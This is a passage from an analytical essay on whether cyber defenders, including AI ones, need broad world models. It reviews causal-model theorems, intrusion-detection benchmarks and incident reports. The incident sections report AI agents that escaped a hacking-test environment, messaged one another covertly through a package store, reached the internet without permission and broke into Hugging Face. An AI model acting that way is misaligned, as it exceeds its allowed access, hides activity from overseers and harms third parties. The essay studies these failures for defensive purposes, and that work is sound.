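Cruise control shows what such a copy can look like. Suppose a car is set to 100 km/h and reaches a long hill that would slow it by 10 km/h if the throttle stayed where it was. A proportional controller adds throttle in proportion to the shortfall, recovering 4 km/h for every 1 km/h missing. The car settles at 98 km/h, where the shortfall of 2 km/h recovers 8 of the 10 km/h. It can't hold 100 km/h, because the extra throttle would disappear along with the shortfall. An integrator keeps adding throttle as long as there is any shortfall, so the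 car returns to 100 km/h. A constant slope follows the rule "stay the same", and the integrator contains that rule because it holds the throttle steady once the shortfall is gone. If the road rose and fell in regular waves, the controller would need an internal oscillator with the same rhythm to cancel them completely.

The integrator contains no map or theory of hills, so a very simple model can satisfy the principle. But engineers have to know the class of disturbances before they build the controller. Attackers can find out which disturbances a defence cancels and send a different kind. To cancel whatever an attacker might try, the defender would need a copy of the attacker, including the attacker's knowledge of the world. The principle doesn't require this of real defenders, since it applies to perfect regulation and most defences can tolerate some error.

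### Adapting to changed conditions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to keep performing well when its environment changes. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected utility and the highest expected utility any policy could achieve. A change, or shift, is an intervention on a variable in the environment, such as fixing its value or adding noise to it.

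Their main theorem concerns an agent whose regret stays below a small number δ under every such shift, and under every random mixture of shifts. For almost all environments, the agent's choices then determine an approximate causal model of every variable that affects its utility. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model is exact when regret is zero. The exceptions are finely tuned environments in which changing some variable happens to make no difference to expected utility.

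The proof finds the mixtures of situations at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a defender must flag a transfer or allow it, and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To learn how likely it thinks theft is in some new situation, researchers tell it that they will replace the transfer with a harmless one with probability q, and otherwise leave it unchanged. If the probability of theft in the new situation is t, the overall probability of theft is (1 − q)t, and the defender should stop flagging when this falls to one half. A defender that switches at q = 0.375 must be treating t as 0.8, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. By repeating this with other variables, the researchers can reconstruct the whole causal model, including relations between variables the defender never observes.

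Richens and Everitt's theorem can apply to a system that only classifies attacks. The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the environment, and they name classification and prediction among the tasks it covers. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do influence the environment.

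If the theorem doesn't apply to a classifier, the more likely reason is that the classifier fails the performance condition. It would have to perform well without retraining after a change to any relevant variable, and probably no existing attack detector does. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, but a less complete model. Their agent is also told which shift has occurred. Lacking that information makes a defender's task harder, so it doesn't reduce what the defender needs to know.

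The theorem implies that the model must include the causes of whatever the utility measures, the causes of those causes, and so on, and can leave out everything else. For programs on an isolated processor, that list may be short. For the hospital's power, it includes the substation, the water company's pumps, the staff who look after the generator, and anyone who can deceive the staff. Designers can shorten the list by changing the hospital. If the hospital has its own turbine, a month's fuel and no outside control of either, the model can leave out the water company's pumping schedule. Such isolation costs money, and it can't remove the staff from the list.

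The theorem does not cover changes that add variables to the environment, which Richens and Everitt note are not naturally interventions. Some unanticipated attacks seem to make such changes. Before Spectre, a typical model of an operating system had no variable for the processor's wrong guesses. An agent with such a model could have adapted perfectly to every shift in its variables and still missed the attack.

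### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* varies the agent's goals rather than its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can observe the state and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are made up of steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action, then return", and the number of steps is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as letting a maintenance robot either repair a machine or find an engineer.

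The regret condition is that, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent).

If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as anyone could. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

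The proof uses goals that amount to bets. The agent must try an action n times and commit at the start to getting a certain result either at most r times or more than r times. If the result's true probability is 0.3 and there are ten tries, the chance of getting it at most twice is 38% and the chance of getting it at most three times is 65%. A good agent therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 3, and anyone who observes the switch learns that the probability is close to 0.3.

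Suppose that restarting a server breaks it 10% of the time, and that δ is 0.1. An agent that can handle goals of depth 51 must know this probability to within about 6 percentage points, and one that can handle depth 501 must know it to within 2. Even a bad agent must know the probability fairly well if its goals are long enough. If δ is 0.9, which allows the agent to succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, its error at depth 501 is still at most 6 points.

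These figures are less informative for rare events, which matter most to a defender. If the restart breaks the server once in a thousand times, the bound at depth 501 with δ at 0.1 is about 0.2 percentage points, twice the probability of failure, so the agent could treat the failure as impossible and still satisfy the condition. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited foresight or imperfect performance don't have to learn low-probability transitions.

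They also prove that agents with one-step goals don't need a world model. Such an agent only has to make something happen immediately after its first action. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, so nobody can extract even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from its choices. A defender that blocks uploads to unlisted addresses probably counts as a one-step agent. But if a defender must judge on Friday whether a new pumping schedule will cut the hospital's power on Sunday, its single verdict depends on a long chain of events.

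In a small test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that violated the regret condition by failing completely on some goals. The researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities from these agents with low average error, as long as the agents did well on average. This suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary, at least in simple environments.

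### Yes-or-no judgments

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves results for average performance, and the agent's task in them is close to a detector's. The agent receives a history of observations, a sequence of actions that somebody will carry out, and a possible event, and it bets on whether the event will happen. If the event's probability is p, the distance from an even chance is m = |p − ½|. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability w has a regret, as a proportion of the best possible success rate, of

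w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If p is 0.9, a regret of 4% means that the agent bets wrongly 4.5% of the time. If p is 0.55, the same regret means that it bets wrongly 22% of the time. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most of the clear cases right, which requires some internal way of telling them apart.

The defender also needs memory. Suppose that in the weekend example the defender asked the storage provider about the company on Saturday, and the account is uploading another file on Sunday. In one history the provider confirmed the contract, and in the other it had never heard of the company. On Sunday the defender sees the same thing in both. A defender that treats the two histories alike must bet badly in at least one of them, and Nayebi uses this to derive a lower bound on its regret. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* makes the related point that agents that aren't told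 which task or environment they face must hold whatever they know about the environment in memory.

A detector that gives only yes-or-no answers needs less knowledge than one that ranks its alarms. Nayebi constructs two environments with the same best bets but different probabilities, so the bets show only whether each probability is above or below 50%. Recovering the probabilities requires offering the agent the same bet against lotteries with many different odds.

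A defender may need to know counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened to a particular server under the other action. Nayebi shows that even a perfect model of the transition probabilities doesn't generally determine them. An agent could meet every condition in these theorems and still be unable to distinguish the two repairs that left equal numbers of servers running, even though only one of them broke healthy servers.

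Average performance also hides ignorance of unusual attacks. Suppose the tests fall into separate groups, such as attacks on networks, on water systems and on staff. Nayebi's bound on how often the agent confuses histories that call for opposite bets, within one group, is

2 × average regret / (group's share of the tests × c),

where c is about 0.89 if the clear cases have probabilities of at least 90% or at most 10%. With an average regret of 1%, the bound is 4.5% for a group that makes up half the tests. For a group that makes up 1% of them it comes to 225%, so there is no constraint at all. The agent could know nothing about that group and still have an excellent record.

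### When the defender sees only part of the world

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent observes everything, which no defender does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows the agent to act partly at random. The agent must now succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent, because one that tossed a coin in every either-or test would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that far simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough for agents that don't act at random.

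The result applies even to an agent that observes nothing useful. The goals in the proof refer to the true state of the environment, and the agent can complete them by wandering at random until it passes through the right states. It needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it commits to one of the alternatives, and it may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to observations instead. If every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it doesn't need to know them.

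How general the defender's model must be depends partly on how the company measures success. If the company grades its defender on what later appears in the security logs, the defender has no reason to model anything the logs don't record. If the grade depends on actual losses, including files that turn up with a competitor a year later, the defender has to model events it will never observe.

Nayebi summarizes the lesson as "Necessity is task-relative" and adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. By definition, a defender's builders have no tests for unanticipated attacks. The theorems suggest that a defender that reliably recognized such attacks, whatever route they took, would have to contain a broad model of those routes. They don't show that any defender can be that reliable, or that a less reliable one would be inadequate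 when combined with strict limits and isolation.

Richens and colleagues prove only that the information in a world model is present in the agent's behaviour as a whole. They make no claim about how the agent uses it. If a large collection of programs met the same conditions, the collection would have to contain that information, but no single program would have to contain all of it.

### Tiling the space of tasks

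Drexler uses this freedom in his proposal. In his Future of Humanity Institute report, he pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region, like a tile on a floor. Broader services are larger tiles, and gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can yet perform.

Drexler suggests that engineers could actually build this space. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as vectors, or lists of numbers, and give similar things similar vectors. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. If tasks and services had vectors in the same space, a program could send each task to the nearest service. Drexler cites a search algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors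 within milliseconds on one processor, and he reports that the retailer Alibaba uses it to match billions of products and customers.

When no existing service can do a task, a second layer of services builds a new one that can. These builders can handle a wide range of tasks, but slowly, because each new service needs data and computing time for training before its first use. When the usual designs and training methods don't work, a third layer can do AI research to look for new ones. Drexler concludes that a collection of services that can extend itself this way is general artificial intelligence, even though it isn't a single agent.

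This is a plausible way to obtain broad competence, but its weakness as a defence is that somebody or something has to notice a gap in coverage. The weekend theft doesn't fall into a gap, because it leaves the same trace as the backup. The matching program therefore sends it to the service that handles backups, which classifies it as a normal backup. Similarity depends on the chosen representation, as it does for anomaly detectors, and an attacker will try to be matched to a service that gives the wrong answer.

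Training is also difficult because a service for a new kind of attack needs examples, and during the first attack of that kind there may be only one, still in progress. Drexler's design competition could provide simulated examples in advance, but only of attacks that the red team has thought of. It is better to train the service to answer a factual question than to recognize the attack. A service that finds out whether a contract exists can learn from millions of ordinary contracts and works just as well in an investigation that nobody foresaw, although something still has to decide that the contract matters.

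### Tasks that do not split

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo doubts that services can divide up every task. His example is writing the essay itself, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed through reading and conversation, and to keep revising it. He doesn't see how several services could share the job of understanding a high-level idea, or how one service that understood it would work with another that wrote the essay.

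He accepts that an intelligent system may have parts, but objects to requiring that people specify them or at least understand what each one does. Networks that learned a whole task at once were already outperforming hand-divided ones in 2019, and he expects people's ideas about where to divide a task to be worse than what training finds. If any part counts as a service, even when nobody knows what it does, then each lobe of the human brain is a service, and calling something a service no longer implies that it is safe. Ngo adds that merging services would be more efficient if many of them need the same abilities.

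Events have supported the last point. Drexler wrote in 2019 that AI systems were notoriously narrow, with separate networks for recognizing faces and classifying images. A single language model can now translate, write programs and summarise contracts. This weakens the case for small tiles, though Drexler's picture allows tiles of any size.

An investigation of an unfamiliar attack resembles Ngo's essay in some ways. An analyst forms an impression of what is going on, looks for something that would confirm it, and changes her mind about what to look for next. But much of the work can be divided. One person can check the contract while another examines the account, and neither needs the analyst's overall impression. Deciding what the findings mean together seems hard to divide.

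### Harm that appears only when fragments meet

In security, unlike in essay writing, an attacker can choose how to divide the harm. Suppose one service watches the water company, another the grid and a third the hospital. On Friday the water company's schedule changes so that all the pumps will start at the same time. The grid operator takes a spare transformer out of use for maintenance. The hospital sends its generator's control unit away for repair. Each event is within the rules, and each service correctly reports nothing wrong, but together the events leave the hospital without power.

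In some cases a service cannot detect its fragment even in principle. An attacker can split a malicious program into two files, the first of which is a string of random bits. The second has a 1 wherever the program differs from the first file and a 0 everywhere else. Neither file alone contains any information about the program. A service that scans one file can only guess, however intelligent it is, and combining the verdicts of two such services doesn't help. A detector that joins the fragments needs the files themselves, or at least more than a verdict on each. The attacker also has to join the files before the program can run, so a monitor on the machine where this happens may catch it. But the hospital's fragments join at its power supply, where a monitor would raise the alarm only when the power fails.

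A program that looked for unlikely coincidences without any information about what the events mean would find too many to investigate. Suppose the defenders watch for 10,000 kinds of event, and each happens independently on one day in a hundred. Any particular three will coincide by chance about once in a million days, or once every 2,700 years. But there are about 167 billion ways to choose three kinds of event, so about 167,000 such coincidences happen every day. To pick out the one that threatens the hospital, the program needs information about how pumps, transformers and generators are related.

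### The component that joins the fragments

Ngo thinks combining services to handle new tasks will itself require a broad understanding of the world. The service in charge, which he calls an overseer, would allocate the others on a large scale and might have to carry out and monitor plans of any length. He guesses that Drexler would reply that the overseer could also be built from bounded services, and that the two of them would then disagree about how well such an overseer could compete.

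Causal theory offers some support for the reply Ngo expects. In the causal models that Richens and Everitt use, the probability of a whole situation is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | its direct causes) × … × P(vₙ | its direct causes).

Different services can supply different factors. The water service might estimate a 90% chance that the new schedule will start all the pumps together. The grid service, given the assumption that this happens while the spare transformer is off, might estimate a 50% chance that the substation fails. The hospital service, given the assumption that the substation fails, might estimate an 80% chance that the generator won't take over. A joining component multiplies the three numbers and gets 36%, easily enough to justify a phone call. This component needs a record that the pumps load the substation and that the substation supplies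 the hospital, but it doesn't need a model of how a pump works. For dependencies that somebody has already recorded, it can therefore be little more than a program that looks them up and multiplies the estimates.

An unanticipated attack may use a link that isn't on the map. For example, someone might use a forged evacuation order to clear the hospital of staff, so that nobody is there to start the generator by hand. The hospital service has a factor for the generator and another service has one for forged messages, but no arrow connects them. The joining component would have to identify the possible connection before it could query either service about it.

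Defenders could search for missing links systematically. A thousand services make 499,500 pairs, and with the computing power that Drexler expects, a program could spend hours on each pair checking whether anything in one field could affect the other. Two specialist services could exchange information, but each would need some knowledge of the other's field to judge which of its own facts might matter there. Training a separate reviewer for each pair would be wasteful, since one reviewer that understood all thousand fields could do every review. Each review would have a set question and a fixed budget. But the reviewer would need a general world model, so the services answer would depend on whether a system with such a model can remain a bounded service.

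## How have narrow and broad defenders fared against attacks they were not built for?

A defender with a general world model is worth its risks only if it recognizes attacks that narrower defenders miss. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that narrow detectors often fail on kinds of attack that were missing from their training. The evidence about broad models is much weaker because researchers have tested language models almost entirely on attacks the models could have read about.

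In these experiments, a "new" attack may belong to a class the defender was not trained on, such as port scanning for a detector trained only on password guessing. It may also be a new instance of a familiar class, such as a known port scan run more slowly. Only an attack from a new class resembles an unanticipated one, and even that is usually new only to the detector, since the researchers must already have examples of it to run the test.

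### Detectors that had never met the attack

Network intrusion detectors usually work from flows, which summarize single connections by features such as duration and packet sizes. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used a corrected dataset of 2017 flows with harmless traffic and six families of attack. Zaro trained each detector on harmless traffic and five of the families and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each family in turn. Zaro always set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of harmless flows would exceed it.

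Two of the four detectors, a random forest and XGBoost, combine the outputs of many decision trees. The other two are neural networks, one convolutional and one a transformer. When no family was missing from training, all four caught at least 99.9% of attack flows. The percentages they caught from a family they had never met were very different:

| Missing family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
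|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding from one source (DoS) | 99 | 98 | 4 | 4 |
| Flooding from many sources (DDoS) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Port scanning | 48 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Password guessing | 57 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Botnet | 94 | 21 | 29 | 18 |
| Web attacks | 59 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| **Average** | **76** | **40** | **26** | **23** |

All four detectors recognized flooding from many sources, probably because their training data still included flooding from one source, which looks similar. Flooding from many sources was therefore closer to a new instance of a known class than to a new class. Without the two flooding families, XGBoost's average drops from 40% to about 11%.

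The results also depended heavily on chance. The transformer caught 88% of botnet flows in one training run and none in the other four, although the runs differed only in their random samples and starting points. The botnet and web families had 221 and 32 test flows per run, so their figures are very uncertain.

Detectors of unusual behaviour did no better. Zaro trained two on harmless traffic alone, and at the same alarm rate they caught 10.5% and 4.6% of attack flows on average. To trigger an alarm, an attack had to look at least as unusual as the most unusual 1% of harmless traffic, and harmless traffic is often very unusual.

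Zaro originally planned to create artificial new attacks by altering known ones, and to use the missing families only to check that the artificial attacks behaved like real new ones. The artificial attacks failed that check. The detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of attacks after the most effective alterations that Zaro tried, which could roughly double a typical feature of a flow. For the two tree-based detectors, an exact search showed that almost none of the tested attacks could escape through any alteration within those limits.

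Like the seL4 proofs, that result gives a strong guarantee inside a boundary drawn around known attacks, but a new family of attacks can lie outside it. Drexler's plan to recognize threats by generalizing from red-team strategies could have the same weakness. A defence tested only on variants of those strategies could score over 99%, as XGBoost did, and then miss most of an attack from a different family.

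Zaro repeated the test on traffic from 2018 with three of the detectors. The averages were 83% for the random forest, 71% for XGBoost and 29% for the convolutional network, so the size of the failure depends a good deal on the data. Both datasets are old, and security engineers knew every attack family in them well. None of the detectors could have learned about the attacks from written descriptions, because they train only on the numbers in the flows.

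Better training methods may help. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) changed the objective that a detector learns from and tested the detector on a class of attack missing from its training. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless event. Their method improved on earlier models by about 0.06 on new classes and by almost nothing on known ones. But a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks. In Zaro's experiment, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on port scans, which were absent from its training, yet caught only 10% of them because most scored below the most suspicious-looking harmless traffic.

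Other researchers have changed the network instead of the attack. In a typical example, *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest trained and tested on the same dataset was 95.1% accurate on one dataset and 99.8% on another, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it was trained on one and tested on the other. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) extends such tests to small detectors for networks of industrial machines, and cites earlier studies that found similar drops in detectors trained without labelled attacks. These failures are harder to interpret than Zaro's because normal traffic also differs between networks. A detector may fail even when the attack is familiar, because what it learned about normal traffic no longer applies.

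### Defenders trained in simulated networks

A flow detector only raises alarms. Other researchers train defenders that also respond to attacks, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a score. They often train and compare these defenders in CybORG, which simulates a company network under attack and is the basis of the CAGE challenge contests.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) tested KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison in the fourth challenge, against the contest's standard attacker and a modified one. The modified attacker had the same possible actions but was quicker to exploit machines and take full control of them, and it kept returning to machines it already controlled. KEEP lost about 187 points per episode to the standard attacker and 1,116 to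 the modified one. H-MARL Expert's losses rose from 136 to 843.

These sixfold losses may not reflect a failure to recognize an unfamiliar attacker. The simulator deducts points for lost work and disrupted services, and the modified attacker concentrates on causing both, so a defender that recognized every intrusion as quickly as before would probably still have lost more points. The attacker was also a new instance, since it only changed how often it used familiar actions.

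Rice and colleagues found that the score is a poor measure of recognition even with the standard attacker. The simulator charges a point for every order to restore a machine from a clean copy, including orders it discards because the defending agent is still busy. These charges made up 41% of KEEP's losses. By KEEP's own criterion, 45.6% of its restore orders were correct, compared with 65.2% for a simple hand-written rule. The rule also recovered more, but when it didn't wait for busy agents, it scored about 333 points worse than KEEP, almost entirely because of the charge.

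The second CAGE challenge allows a cleaner comparison because it has two attackers that take different routes to the same target. B-Line knows the fastest path to an important server, while Meander searches each part of the network before moving on. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes defenders trained against one attacker and tested against both, and calls the contest's top defenders brittle and overfitted to their environment. Its own defenders represent the network as a graph of machines and connections, and the paper credits this design with helping them cope with new attackers. Against unseen attackers, though, they did about as well as an existing defender with a different design. This is mild evidence that a better-structured model of the network helps, but it can't show whether broader knowledge would help, because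 none of these defenders has any information about the world outside the simulator.

### Language models as investigators

Large language models are the closest existing thing to a defender with a general world model. Their training text covers companies, contracts, software and crime, and they can use search tools to investigate an incident. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested several on Boss of the SOC, a public set of security logs and questions that the software company Splunk released to train analysts. The questions cover a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company.

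Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 93.9% of the available points. But the logs and the questions have been public since 2017, so Kassianik and colleagues also asked six of the models the same questions without giving them any logs or tools. In one version of this test the models received the answers to earlier questions in the investigation, and in the other they received only the question. The percentages of points were:

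| Model | With logs and tools | Earlier answers, no logs | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 62.1 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4 | 77.2 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9 | 74.8 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1 | 39.3 | 18.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 19.9 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7 | 18.9 | 13.1 |

Three models could earn at least half the points without seeing any evidence, most likely because they had absorbed the answers in training. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna are more informative. Both models earned under 20% of the points without the logs and over 80% with them, so most of their success seems to have come from investigation. Memory may still have helped them in ways the test couldn't detect, such as by suggesting where to search.

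The models differed in how well they chose what to look up. Opus 4.8 used 603 tool calls for the whole test, while DeepSeek v4 Flash used 4,450 and scored 73.0%. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit raised its score by less than a point. Small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% in a later run.

An analyst answering these questions already knows that an attack took place and has to fill in details. Language models have done much worse at recognizing attacks in the first place. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 raw Windows log records and asked them to identify every malicious event, with no guiding questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events on average.

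This result is better than it sounds, because a model that flags four of a campaign's hundred malicious events may still prompt a person to investigate and find the rest. Each hunt also allowed only 50 database queries, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. The same article reports that none of 11 models passed a later run, which required finding half the events in every category of attack. Simbian, the security company behind the benchmark, has a commercial interest in these failures. SecurityBrief US quotes its claim that the models reach 95% accuracy in customers' networks with Simbian's own additions.

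The scoring is a more serious problem for comparing narrow and broad defenders. Chona and colleagues used Sigma rules, which describe known signs of attack in a public format, to help decide which events were malicious, so a collection of narrow rules defined the correct answers. A language model would get no credit for recognizing something harmful that no rule covered. The attacks were recordings of documented procedures with the names and times changed, so they were new instances of techniques the models could have read about.

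Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models from 2025 on shorter extracts from logs. Some of the 51 scenarios were harmless, and others were based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. When asked to classify extracts from a large public dataset as harmful or harmless, all five models flagged all five attacks. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of the 145 harmless extracts, and GPT-5 flagged 12. When asked to find every case of an attacker moving from one machine to another, the best model found 7 of 19.

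The models' explanations for their false alarms show that they often flagged logs because of odd file names or large amounts of activity. So a system with broad knowledge can still judge like an anomaly detector. Smaller models sometimes matched or outperformed larger ones, which is a reason to doubt that knowing more was the main advantage. The test also gave the models little chance to use broad knowledge to connect events. Anand and colleagues divided long logs into pieces, had the model judge each piece separately, and combined the answers afterwards, so no model could connect clues from different pieces.

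Earlier tests of language models had similar limits. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) asks 7,542 questions about logs from a Microsoft cloud system, and the best model at first earned a reward of 0.606 out of 1. The questions came from chains of evidence that experts' detection rules had already picked out, and each question started the model partway along a chain. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests models on malware reports and threat articles. Cyber Security News gives accuracies of about 15% to 28% on the malware reports and 43% to 53% on the threat articles. These figures predate the models of 2026.

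Newer benchmarks are closer to real investigations. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which criticises *CyberSOCEval* for relying on multiple-choice questions, asks models to find dishonest insiders in 51 days of simulated records from an invented organisation. The models couldn't have read about those particular people, although they have probably read a great deal about insider crime. *SecRespond* (2026) has an AI agent investigate a compromised practice network and write a report, which another language model grades against a list of findings. In both benchmarks, researchers still have to decide the right answer beforehand.

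### The missing experiment

No study isolates the breadth of a defender's world model as the cause of better detection. The random forest's 76% can't be compared with Claude's 3.8%, because the data, task and scoring method all differed. Even if a language model and a flow detector were compared on the same task with the same scoring, the result wouldn't show whether breadth mattered, because they also differ in size, training and the information they receive. Zaro's four detectors received the same data and none had broad knowledge, yet their averages ranged from 23% to 76%, so a gap of that size between a narrow defender and a broad one could also have causes other than breadth.

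*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* describes a 2025 experiment in which language models and defenders trained by reinforcement learning played side by side in CAGE 4, a simulator built around machines and scripted attackers. The setup is promising for comparing broad and narrow defenders, but it gives them little opportunity to use knowledge of contracts or human motives. A broad model might lose there because it is slow, or win because it can read instructions, and neither result would show how much its broad knowledge helps.

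A better experiment would train two defenders of the same size on the same attacks, but give only one of them general knowledge of people, businesses and machines. After training, a red team would invent a class of attack that neither defender could have read about. The researchers would mix these attacks with legitimate activity that looks almost the same, as the backup looks like the theft, and let both defenders look up the same outside facts. If the broader defender caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms, that would directly support premise 4. Until someone runs this experiment, real incidents are a useful second source of evidence, although a company rarely knows which attacks it has missed.

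### How Hugging Face noticed a break-in

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills, and had escaped the test environment. Hugging Face knew none of this when it discovered the intrusion early the following week.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's anomaly-detection system with detecting a break-in. The system uses a language model to separate real warning signs from everyday noise, and the company says that correlating several of these signs revealed the break-in. So both narrow and broad components contributed. Hugging Face doesn't say whether the language model, another program or a person correlated the signs, or what the same alarms would have revealed without the language model.

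By the time the attack was recognized, the intruders had already collected passwords and moved through several groups of servers. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delay was partly the time it took to get a person to look.

Hugging Face also recognized the attack without knowing what the attackers wanted or which AI model was attacking it. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were after answers to a hacking test, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". To recognize the attack, the company only needed to know that someone was in its systems without permission. This is good evidence against the claim that a defender must always model intent. Knowing the goal would still have helped the company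 predict what the intruders would take, since it had to spend days checking whether they had reached customers' data.

It is unclear how new the attack was. The agents used unpatched flaws in Hugging Face's software, but they also stole credentials and moved between machines, which are among the most familiar stages of a break-in. Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing rules cover these behaviours. It made that claim after the attack became public, and it is easier to match rules to an attack once somebody has described every step. Still, the narrow rules might have detected the later stages, even if none covered the way in.

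Once it knew about the attack, Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

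### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI had more information about the agents than Hugging Face did, and had it earlier. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several occasions when its staff or its monitoring tools noticed something wrong:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a store of software packages. Around the same time the team saw agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to.
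- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, in which a program checks many network connections for a way in. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **5 July.** Another alarm followed a failure of the package store. Staff found evidence that somebody had taken control of it, shut it down and cancelled the agents' credentials. Hacking tests resumed two days later.
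- **19 July.** OpenAI detected more suspicious activity, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended.

The narrow alarm in June detected real misbehaviour two weeks before the break-in, but people with plenty of context then decided to let the test continue. That context may have misled them, since scanning a network looks less alarming when a program is supposed to be practising hacking. A broader model could have made the same mistake if it gave that explanation the same weight.

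OpenAI also failed to put the warning signs together. It reports that one team had observed the agents sending messages to one another in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't know how important such messages were. As with the hospital's pumps and generator, different people held different parts of the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

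The decisive clue came from outside OpenAI's own network. After the alarm of 19 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' records and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI's logs could not have shown this, so someone had to decide to contact Hugging Face.

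There is little independent evidence about how OpenAI reached these judgments. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis in August. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, and that they concentrated on how the agents worked together. That period ended almost a week before the alarm that led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

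OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its public products, which were switched off for the tests, would have identified the agents' activity as unsafe. Nobody can repeat the July events to test this claim. The company plans to monitor more of what its models write as they reason, which could reveal an agent's aims more directly than a record of its actions. A victim such as Hugging Face wouldn't be able to see the reasoning of someone else's agents.

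### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude models to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did most of the practical work. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, and its investigators spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign while closing accounts and warning the affected organisations.

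Claude had a broad model of the world and was closer to the attack than anyone, but it held false beliefs about its users and kept helping them. Anthropic's investigators could see activity across many sessions, which probably mattered more than any difference in general knowledge. Claude had failed to stop the attack from inside a conversation, but it later helped the investigators analyse the data.

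Anthropic said little publicly about the first warning sign. It could have been a narrow classifier, an unusual pattern of use or an analyst's hunch, so the case is poor evidence about what a defender needs to recognize an attack in the first place. The techniques were also largely familiar, and what was new was how much of the work the AI did and how fast.

### People with context

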